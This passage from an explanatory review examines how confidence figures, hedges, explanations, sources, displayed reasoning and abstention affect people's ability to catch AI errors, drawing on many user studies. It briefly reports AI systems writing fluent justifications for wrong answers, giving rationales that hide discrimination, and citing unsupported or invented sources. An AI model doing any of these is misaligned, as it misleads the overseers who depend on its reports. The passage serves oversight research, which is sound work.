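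That responsiveness did harm when the probabilities were wrong. For some cases that the AI had got right, the researchers moved the highest probability to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Among the 155 people in this test, a median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3. Every experience group was susceptible, including people with more than ten years' practice. The researchers created these errors, and a real network might assign lower probabilities to its wrong answers. But the same harm could occur when a network is given a kind of image it was not trained on and still assigns a high probability to a wrong diagnosis.

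How much the AI helped also depended on raters' own confidence, which the researchers inferred from how quickly raters answered. Experts gained about 13 points from the AI when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident. The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI, but confident experts in the study still switched their answers about 30% of the time when the AI disagreed. The suggestion also depends on experts being confident only when they are right, which was usually the case here but may not be for unfamiliar diseases.

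### How radiologists combine a probability with their own opinion

Zhang and colleagues' participants may have failed to improve because they knew nothing the AI didn't. Radiologists often know more than the AI because they can read a patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied whether professional radiologists received the AI's predictions and this kind of contextual information. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

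They attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of what they had already seen. To see what each mistake does, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist looks at it and thinks the chance is 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1.

If the AI also states 80%, and the radiologist treats this as separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. But the AI and the radiologist may have reacted to the same shadow on the same image. In the extreme case where the AI adds nothing new, the right figure is still 80%, so the chance of a mistake is 20%, not the 6% the radiologist believes. A radiologist who is 94% sure is unlikely to look again. Similarly, car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study overrode fewer errors after seeing two of the AI's verdicts agree.

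Now suppose the AI states 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and really has used different evidence. The combined odds should be 4 to 9, about a 31% chance, and the radiologist should change the diagnosis. If the radiologist gives the AI half its proper weight, its odds count as only 1 to 3. The combined odds are then 4 to 3, a 57% chance, and the radiologist keeps a diagnosis that is probably wrong.

The radiologist would make both mistakes even if the AI's number were perfectly calibrated, because combining two opinions requires knowing how much they overlap, and a percentage doesn't contain that information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with the AI's help.

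### When a language model says it isn't sure

Language models can express doubt in words, which people often find more intuitive than percentages, though words are less precise. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 and selected them so that half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

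| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half of the answers with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half of the answers with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% (same answer by their own route) | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They also made people less willing to use the system again. People who never saw the AI still did best, as one might expect given that it was wrong half the time.

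This result is odd because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so people could not have used the hedges to locate the errors. An exploratory analysis in the same paper suggests another explanation.

| Answers | Right answers followed | Wrong answers overridden | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
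| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |

Within the first-person group, people were more willing to override hedged answers than unhedged ones, but equally good at telling right from wrong in both, as expected if the hedge was uninformative. But this group was better than the group without hedges at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when the answers were unhedged. The most likely explanation is that seeing some hedges prompted people to check more. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, compared with 19% in the group without hedges. The estimates are rough because the test included only four wrong answers.

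*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also found a benefit from a warning that contained no information about the case. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was deliberately good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third saw coloured highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw reasoning that did not state the answer. The table gives results for the logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

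| Display | Switched to helpful advice | Kept own answer against unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting is the only one of these displays that marks specific parts of the advice as doubtful, but it mostly made people more reluctant to take any advice. The colours showed the probability the model had given each word, with stronger red for words below about 37%. Word probability is a poor guide to truth, because a model may give a word in a correct sentence a low probability when a synonym would also fit, or produce a false sentence in which every word was predictable. Participants who saw highlighting also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

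The fixed reminder was the only display that significantly improved the balance between taking good advice and taking bad advice (p = 0.04). I would not rely much on this result, because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, the improvement did not appear in the bean-counting task, and Skitka's students ignored a similar instruction to verify. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

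Hedges should help readers more if they appear mainly on wrong answers than if they appear at random. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models expressed doubt in a poorly calibrated way and were often overconfident, but those studies examined models that are now several generations old. Even a model with good internal estimates may fail to convey them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal probabilities with readers' judgments of the models' accuracy. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made readers more confident but were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's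 internal confidence, readers overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Should the number fit the reader?

If people misread accurate probabilities, a designer could change the displayed numbers to compensate, as Nizri and colleagues tried. They relied on prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula and setting they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so their method would show roughly 90% when the true chance is about 80%.

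Nizri and colleagues tested this on loan applications and on rain forecasts, for which 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the predictions. Adding the correction significantly raised the correlation between the two, though people reported no more trust in the system. Nizri and colleagues also describe work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence led people to make more accurate final decisions.

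Both results make sense if people give an AI too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did, because exaggeration then compensates. But for oversight, the harm from exaggerating seems to outweigh the benefit. A closer match between decisions and predictions doesn't show that people catch more errors, and an exaggerated number is just as persuasive when the AI is wrong. It would also mislead any overseer who had learned to take percentages at face value.

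Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions with a confidence number even if it is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a rational person who would act at given levels of their own and the AI's confidence would also act if either were higher. The table gives an example with 400 patients, 100 in each cell.

| | AI states 40% | AI states 60% |
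|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the disease | 10 have it | 80 have it |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 70 have it | 40 have it |

The AI is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients in the first column and 120 of the 200 in the second have the disease. The doctor's suspicions are also informative on average, since 55% of the patients the doctor suspects are ill have the disease, against 45% of the others. Yet only 40% of the patients whom both rate as more likely to be ill have it. Perhaps a harmless scar on the image leads both of them to overestimate the risk, while the doctor's suspicions in the first column come from symptoms the AI can't see.

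If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only the groups with 70 and 80 sick patients, which leads to 100 mistakes. But a doctor who treats a suspected case at 40% will surely treat one at 60%. That doctor's best policy is to treat everyone outside the top-left cell, which leads to 120 mistakes.

Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. The four cells would then show 10%, 80%, 70% and 40%, and a doctor who treats whenever the figure is above 50% would make the best decisions. These figures are still calibrated, unlike exaggerated ones, and more finely than before. So the disagreement is over whether calibration on average is enough for someone who also has their own information.

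The practical drawbacks are that the doctor has to give an opinion before the system shows a figure, and that the system needs enough past cases at each level of confidence. Two doctors could also see different numbers for the same patient, which would be awkward to explain in a second opinion or in court.

There is still little evidence that fitting an AI's confidence to people's own helps them. In data from four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only in the task where its confidence fitted theirs best, which was recognising cities in photographs. They caution that the tasks differed in other ways. They then ran an experiment in which 703 people played a card game, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn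 from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw to vary how well its numbers fitted the players' confidence. In the group with the worst fit, piles that were redder than the AI's figure looked less red than they were, and piles that were less red than the figure looked redder. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the groups with better fit switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

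That effect is large, but it came from changing the players' evidence, which no designer can do. The fourth group tests a format better. Its players saw the same misleading samples as the group with the worst fit, but the researchers adjusted the AI's numbers using games by 302 other people. Performance improved by about two percentage points. The evidence for this was strong when players' first guess was the best one and weak when it was not. The researchers think a finer adjustment with more data would do better.

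A good fit may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studied someone who starts without knowing this and improves with practice. With three levels of personal confidence and ten levels of AI confidence, the person may in general have to learn the right decision for each of 30 combinations. If the numbers fit perfectly, the person only needs to learn how high the AI's confidence must be before acting, at each of the three levels of their own confidence.

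Let H and B be the numbers of human and AI confidence levels, and T the number of decisions. In the worst case, the total loss from learning grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With a perfect fit, a simple method keeps it to about √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran their learning method on data from two earlier studies and found that assuming a perfect fit could still help when the fit was imperfect. They did not test whether people learn this way. The method also needs the true outcome after every decision, including what would have happened under the other choice. This information is available to a doctor who starts antibiotics while waiting for a lab culture, but not to a judge who keeps a defendant in jail.

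## Adding explanations and sources

A confidence figure can show an overseer which answers to doubt, but not what might be wrong with them. Designers add explanations to provide that information. The table shows four common kinds, using the chest scan from earlier.

| Kind of explanation | Example for a suspected embolism | What the radiologist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted input features | Colour over the parts of the scan that most affected the answer | Whether those parts are medically relevant |
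| Similar examples | Three earlier scans with confirmed embolisms | Whether this scan really resembles them |
| Written reasons | "Contrast dye fails to fill part of the lower right artery" | Whether that is true, and whether it points to a clot |
| Cited sources | A link to the patient's previous scan report | Whether the report exists and supports the answer |

Explanations can expose faults in an AI's answer. If the colour falls on a rib, or the artery named in the written reason is plainly full of dye, the radiologist has grounds to reject the answer. But people may not examine the reasons, and may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable, even though a language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

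These two accounts predict different behaviour. If explanations expose faults, overseers' sensitivity should rise, so that they override more wrong answers without overriding more right ones. If explanations only persuade, overseers' override threshold should rise, so that they override fewer answers of both kinds.

### When people and the AI are equally accurate

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a common weakness in early experiments that seemed to show explanations helped. The AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have improved their results. For example, people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake with the help of an AI and its explanations were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone.

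Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy when working alone in pilot tests.

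Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. For the reviews, some people also saw the words that favoured the AI's answer highlighted, and others saw highlighting for both possible answers. An "adaptive" version highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median. The logic questions came with one- or two-sentence arguments that the researchers wrote themselves, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

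People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern.

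The book reviews were an exception, because the highlighting raised accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes without help. Participants learned after each review whether they were right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

The adaptive version made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but it did not improve their final accuracy. For each kind of review, seven of the AI's eight errors fell among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so the confidence figure already showed people where most of the errors were. To do better, they had to separate those seven errors from the 18 right answers in the same group, and the highlighting did not help them enough to do that.

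Participants valued the explanations anyway. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Explanations that make checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues replied that explanations had little chance to help in these tasks. The reviews may have been too easy to need an explanation, and the arguments about logic questions too hard to check. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when checking them was much easier than doing the task.

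The researchers tested this with mazes because they could vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests chose correctly 83.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall. Across five experiments with 731 online participants, the researchers used the following displays.

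| Display | What participants saw when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The suggested exit |
| Written path | A list of moves ("left, up, right, up"), one of which crossed a wall |
| Highlighted path | A coloured line that crossed a wall somewhere on its way to the exit |
| Incomplete path | A coloured line that stopped when it crossed a wall |
| Two-colour path | A coloured line that turned blue after crossing a wall |

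The first experiment varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. The highlighted path made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve. With the path, people also made more correct decisions overall in these large mazes, so it had not simply made them distrust the AI.

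The second experiment compared the highlighted path with the written one. Both contained the same information, but readers of the written path had to trace every move on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path and about as many as people who saw no explanation, so the written path neither helped them catch errors nor made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

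In the third experiment, nobody who saw the two-colour path accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw it, with three wrong answers each, so even if their decisions were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Also, software that can change the colour of a line at a wall has already found the error, so it could reject the path itself. The result shows that people act on an obvious sign of error, but most systems can't produce one.

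The last two experiments tested whether people weigh costs and benefits. In one, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The other measured how much explanations were worth to 76 people. They could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or 50 credits for one that also had an explanation. If they chose the explanation, the next offer fell to 25 credits, and if they declined it, the offer rose to 75. After five choices, the gap between the two offers showed how much pay a person would give up for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

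These results fit the checking inequality from earlier, but mazes are unusually suited to this kind of explanation. Anyone who follows a path to an exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is right. Highlighted words in a review don't prove that the AI's answer is right, because they can accurately show what influenced the AI even when its answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal, unlike real ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and may need to build some.

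### Highlighted features and similar examples in practice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggested doses shifted the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with what they chose without advice. When they also saw which patient data had most influenced the AI, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The explanation had no detectable effect on how far doctors followed the advice, and their ratings of its usefulness did not predict whether they followed the advice.

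Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether they caught its errors. Some doctors commented that the data listed as influential made no physiological sense. That could mean the advice was bad, but an AI trained on thousands of patients may also have found a real pattern that doctors have never noticed. The list doesn't help a doctor tell whether the AI has made a mistake or found such a pattern.

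Some faults, such as discrimination, are easier to recognise. In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. They were rejecting unfair treatment rather than correcting a wrong forecast, since the AI's recommendation maximised profit.

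However, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This effect faded when the explanations hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that people were avoiding the demographic information. An organisation that pays its overseers by results may therefore find that they skip optional explanations. Explanations must also reflect what the AI used, because a language model that disadvantaged women could still write a rationale that mentioned only income and debt.

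Showing people similar examples has had mixed results. The examples worked better than lists of ingredients in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, but they did not help the skin-cancer raters in Tschandl and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that most people can see whether two plates of food are alike, while comparing two skin lesions takes much the same skill as diagnosing one.

Intensive care doctors also gave low ratings to explanations that showed similar past cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. A screen showed safe or unsafe advice from a fictional AI, with four explanations side by side. The doctors rated the usefulness of similar past cases at 1.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared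 with 3.2 for the explanations in general.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with so few doctors, this difference could have been due to chance. The doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong, but there was no clear sign that they used the explanations to find out what.

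### Written reasons and cited sources

Language models give written reasons by default, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They define an explanation as the details that support an answer, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached it.

Researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning, and they looked for sources to verify its details. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI product. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and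 with and without clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which is mostly what the persuasion account predicts. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers, so they raised sensitivity.

Explanations that contradicted themselves were the exception. For example, a response might deny that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. Readers can find such a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, which makes it one of the few easy checks on a written argument. But the inconsistencies arose naturally and were not randomly assigned, so the questions that produced them may have differed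 in other ways.

Sources also have weaknesses. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines attached inaccurate sources and made statements their sources did not support, and that ChatGPT invented medical references. Participants in the earlier experiment on hedged answers rarely clicked on links, but an unopened link can still make an answer look well founded. Both sources and explanations made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Designers can make checking easier by linking to the relevant sentence instead of a long document. They can also go further and remove the AI's reasons and verdict, which is called evidence-only assistance.

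### Persuasive reasons in a real selection process

People can look up the answers to quiz questions, but overseers often judge cases in which the right answer is less clear, such as which projects deserve funding. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, all submitted to a competition for social projects run by the organisation MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each project, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written reasons for it.

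Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. When the AI also gave written reasons, evaluators followed it even more often, but their decisions were no better. Evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI recommendations still helped when they came with written reasons. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI help made better decisions than people alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the research, which found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. According to that version, the reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more projects that an independent expert panel thought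 should advance. The researchers attribute this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects the AI's advice.

The panel's experts can be wrong about which projects will succeed. Still, wrong rejections are a serious problem in any screening process because nobody looks at a rejected project again, whereas later judges can still turn down a weak project that the AI wrongly recommends.

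Both this experiment and Theta's contradictory answers suggest that people use consistency as a clue to whether an AI is right. Its usefulness depends on how often wrong answers come with inconsistent reasons. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its reasons are visibly inconsistent for 40 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 915 answers with consistent reasons, 60 are wrong, or about 6.6%, compared with 10% of all answers. If the AI writes better and gives inconsistent reasons for only 10 of its wrong answers, about 9.5% of the answers with consistent reasons are wrong, so the overseer learns almost nothing from consistency. An overseer who had learned from an older model to trust consistent reasons would now rely on them too much.

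### When the overseer knows something the AI does not

Many models now reason in text before answering, and some products display that text. Reading it might help an overseer who has information the model lacks, because the reasoning should show that the information is missing. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

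Participants predicted whether a company would hire each candidate, using ten past decisions as a guide. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants made a prediction first, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final prediction. Some saw the recommendation without reasoning, some with one line of argument, and some with three.

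| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra rating | Rise in accuracy with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the extra rating and agreed less with the AI once they had it. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with it more often, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference, and deciding beforehand didn't protect them either.

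Chen and colleagues conclude that the displayed reasoning made participants rely less on what only they knew. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures improvement from the first half to the second. Displayed reasoning had already slightly improved decisions in the first half, when following the AI was a good strategy, so the groups that saw it had less room to improve. The agreement rates in the second half are more direct evidence, although they don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. The task was also artificial, and an experienced recruiter might give more weight to a personal impression than participants gave to a number on a screen.

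If the effect carries over, it matters most where organisations employ overseers for their knowledge. A doctor who has examined the patient is in the same position as these participants. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, who seemed to benefit from step-by-step reasoning, had not examined their patients.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

The same kind of explanation can also give opposite results in different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on visual puzzles and one on LSAT questions, all with university students. In each puzzle, students had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options.

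In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either written or a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the AI's answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed average confidence. Seeing the explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy was 48.8%, no better than before.

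In the other two experiments, a separate group of 20 students used each display. Every student solved ten problems, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The table shows the main results, including how often students recovered from the AI's errors.

| Task | Display | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Answer with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
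| Visual puzzles | Answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal logic | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Verbal logic | Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Verbal logic | Answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Verbal logic | Answer with AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Of all the displays, written explanations had the lowest recovery rate for the puzzles but the highest for verbal logic. Students who saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% of the logic questions right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only its answer and 60% for the AI alone. This is the clearest case so far of written explanations helping people both to follow right answers and to recover from wrong ones.

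However, the groups were small. Each recovery rate comes from 80 decisions, so the puzzle rates represent 13 recoveries with explanations and 30 with probabilities. The puzzle displays did not differ significantly (p = 0.055). For verbal logic, the paper reports a highly significant difference in recovery but gives the same test statistic for accuracy, so one may be a copying error. A simple comparison of the 38 recoveries with the AI's explanation and the 22 with the answer alone gives p ≈ 0.01. This somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats decisions by the same student as independent.

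The reversal could be because some explanations are easier to check than others. A student who reads that the number of triangles increases across each row has to match the words to the picture, much as people had to trace the written path through a maze. A sentence about a flaw in an argument is easier to check against the argument, because both are in words. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, among others.

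But the explanations also differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to justify the answer it selected as best. For the logic questions, they prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 to describe each of the four options and its relation to the question. So a student who received a wrong recommendation on a logic question also had a short description of the right option, which could help them recover from the error even if the explanation was no easier to check. Restating each option in simpler words may also have helped students who found the original English difficult. The researchers did not test students' language skills, so this possibility remains open.

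The AI's explanations may also have worked better than the expert ones because their content differed. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from Bansal's study, in which researchers had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the expert explanation could therefore be the best case for a wrong answer, while GPT-5 had no instruction to defend its answer.

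The comparison with probabilities has another problem. The puzzle probabilities came from a different AI, a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each display to keep the number of errors at four. Students who saw probabilities may therefore have faced errors that were easier to spot. The network also tended to spread its probabilities across several options, whereas GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. This could explain why probabilities looked better on the puzzles than on the logic questions, regardless of what effect the written explanations had.

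A fairer test would keep the problems and the AI's errors the same for everyone. For the puzzles, one group could see the supposed pattern drawn on the grid while another read it in words. For the logic questions, one group could read about every option and another only about the recommended one. If the results showed that ease of checking matters most, designers should put explanations in the same form as the evidence. If covering every option matters most, they should also describe the alternatives, although people would then have more to read and might get the same false sense of completeness that may have misled radiologists who saw a ranked list.

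## Letting the system withhold its answer

Explanations and sources give an overseer more information for judging an answer. A designer can also have the system abstain, which researchers also call deferring to a person, on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The overseer then can't accept a wrong answer from the system on those cases, but has to decide them without its help, and they may be the hardest ones.

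### Setting the threshold

A system that abstains can be described by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. Coverage in this sense is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. Most systems abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, a designer can run the system on past cases with known answers and see how both figures change as the threshold moves.

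Suppose an AI is right on 99% of the 400 cases it is most confident about, 93% of the next 400 and 60% of the last 200. People working without the AI are right on 85% of the middle group and 72% of the last. The table assumes that the AI's answer is final whenever it gives one.

| Cases the AI answers | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases | Right answers, AI | Right answers, people | Total right |
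|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 11.2% | 888 | – | 888 |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 4% | 768 | 144 | 912 |
| The 400 most confident | 40% | 1% | 396 | 484 | 880 |

The strictest threshold has the lowest error rate on answered cases but the lowest overall accuracy, because it gives people 400 cases that the AI handles better than they do. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate for a system that lowers the combined accuracy of the AI and people. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is the point where the AI's accuracy drops below people's. People's time also matters. Handing over 200 cases here gains 24 right answers, or about one for every eight cases a person decides.

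The total of 912 also depends on people doing as well on the handed-over cases as they do alone. If the screen still shows the AI's answer and this lowers their accuracy to 62%, they get only 124 of the 200 right. The total is then 892, four more than the AI gets right by itself. A designer who sets the threshold using old human decisions can't foresee this drop, because the people who made those decisions had no AI answer to follow.

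### Announcing that the AI has abstained

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured how people's accuracy depends on what they learn about the AI's abstention. The study used photographs from motion-triggered cameras that conservationists set up in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, usually because heat or wind triggered the camera.

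An AI scored each picture from 0 to 1 for whether it showed an animal, and the system handed pictures that scored between two limits to people. The researchers looked for the pair of limits with the highest expected accuracy, while capping the share of pictures that people would have to judge. They settled on handing over about 1%, which would take people at most about three hours a month, compared with roughly 302 hours for checking everything. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it handed over.

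In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 pictures that the AI had handed over, 20 with each of the four kinds of message in the table. Participants didn't know that the AI had handed over every picture. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half.

| Message with the picture | Participants right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction, such as "no animal present" | About 56.5% |
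| Both the deferral and the prediction | About 59% |

The last two figures are estimates from the averages in the paper. Overall, announcing the deferral made people more accurate and showing the prediction made them less accurate, and neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. The gain was probably smaller because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same pictures, rather than because people found wrong predictions more convincing. Most people already agreed with the AI on pictures it got right, so there were fewer left to persuade. The published figures imply that seeing the prediction changed about one in six of the judgements that would otherwise have differed from it to match it, whether it was right or wrong,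 so it didn't help people tell good predictions from bad.

The benefit of the deferral message is harder to explain. Bondi and colleagues think it made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. It can't have helped people find the harder pictures, because the AI had handed over all of them. Randomly placed hedges also improved people's answers in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, apparently by prompting people to check more. People who see only handed-over cases at work would get the same message every time and might stop noticing it. Two wildlife experts who took Bondi and colleagues' test also did better with the message, although the other effects differed between them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same wording would work best in every setting.

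### When the AI's guess is worth showing

Whether people should see the AI's guess on a handed-over case depends on how often that guess is right. Call this share q. With the effects that Bondi and colleagues measured, showing the prediction alone improves average accuracy only if

5.1 × q > 8.7 × (1 − q)

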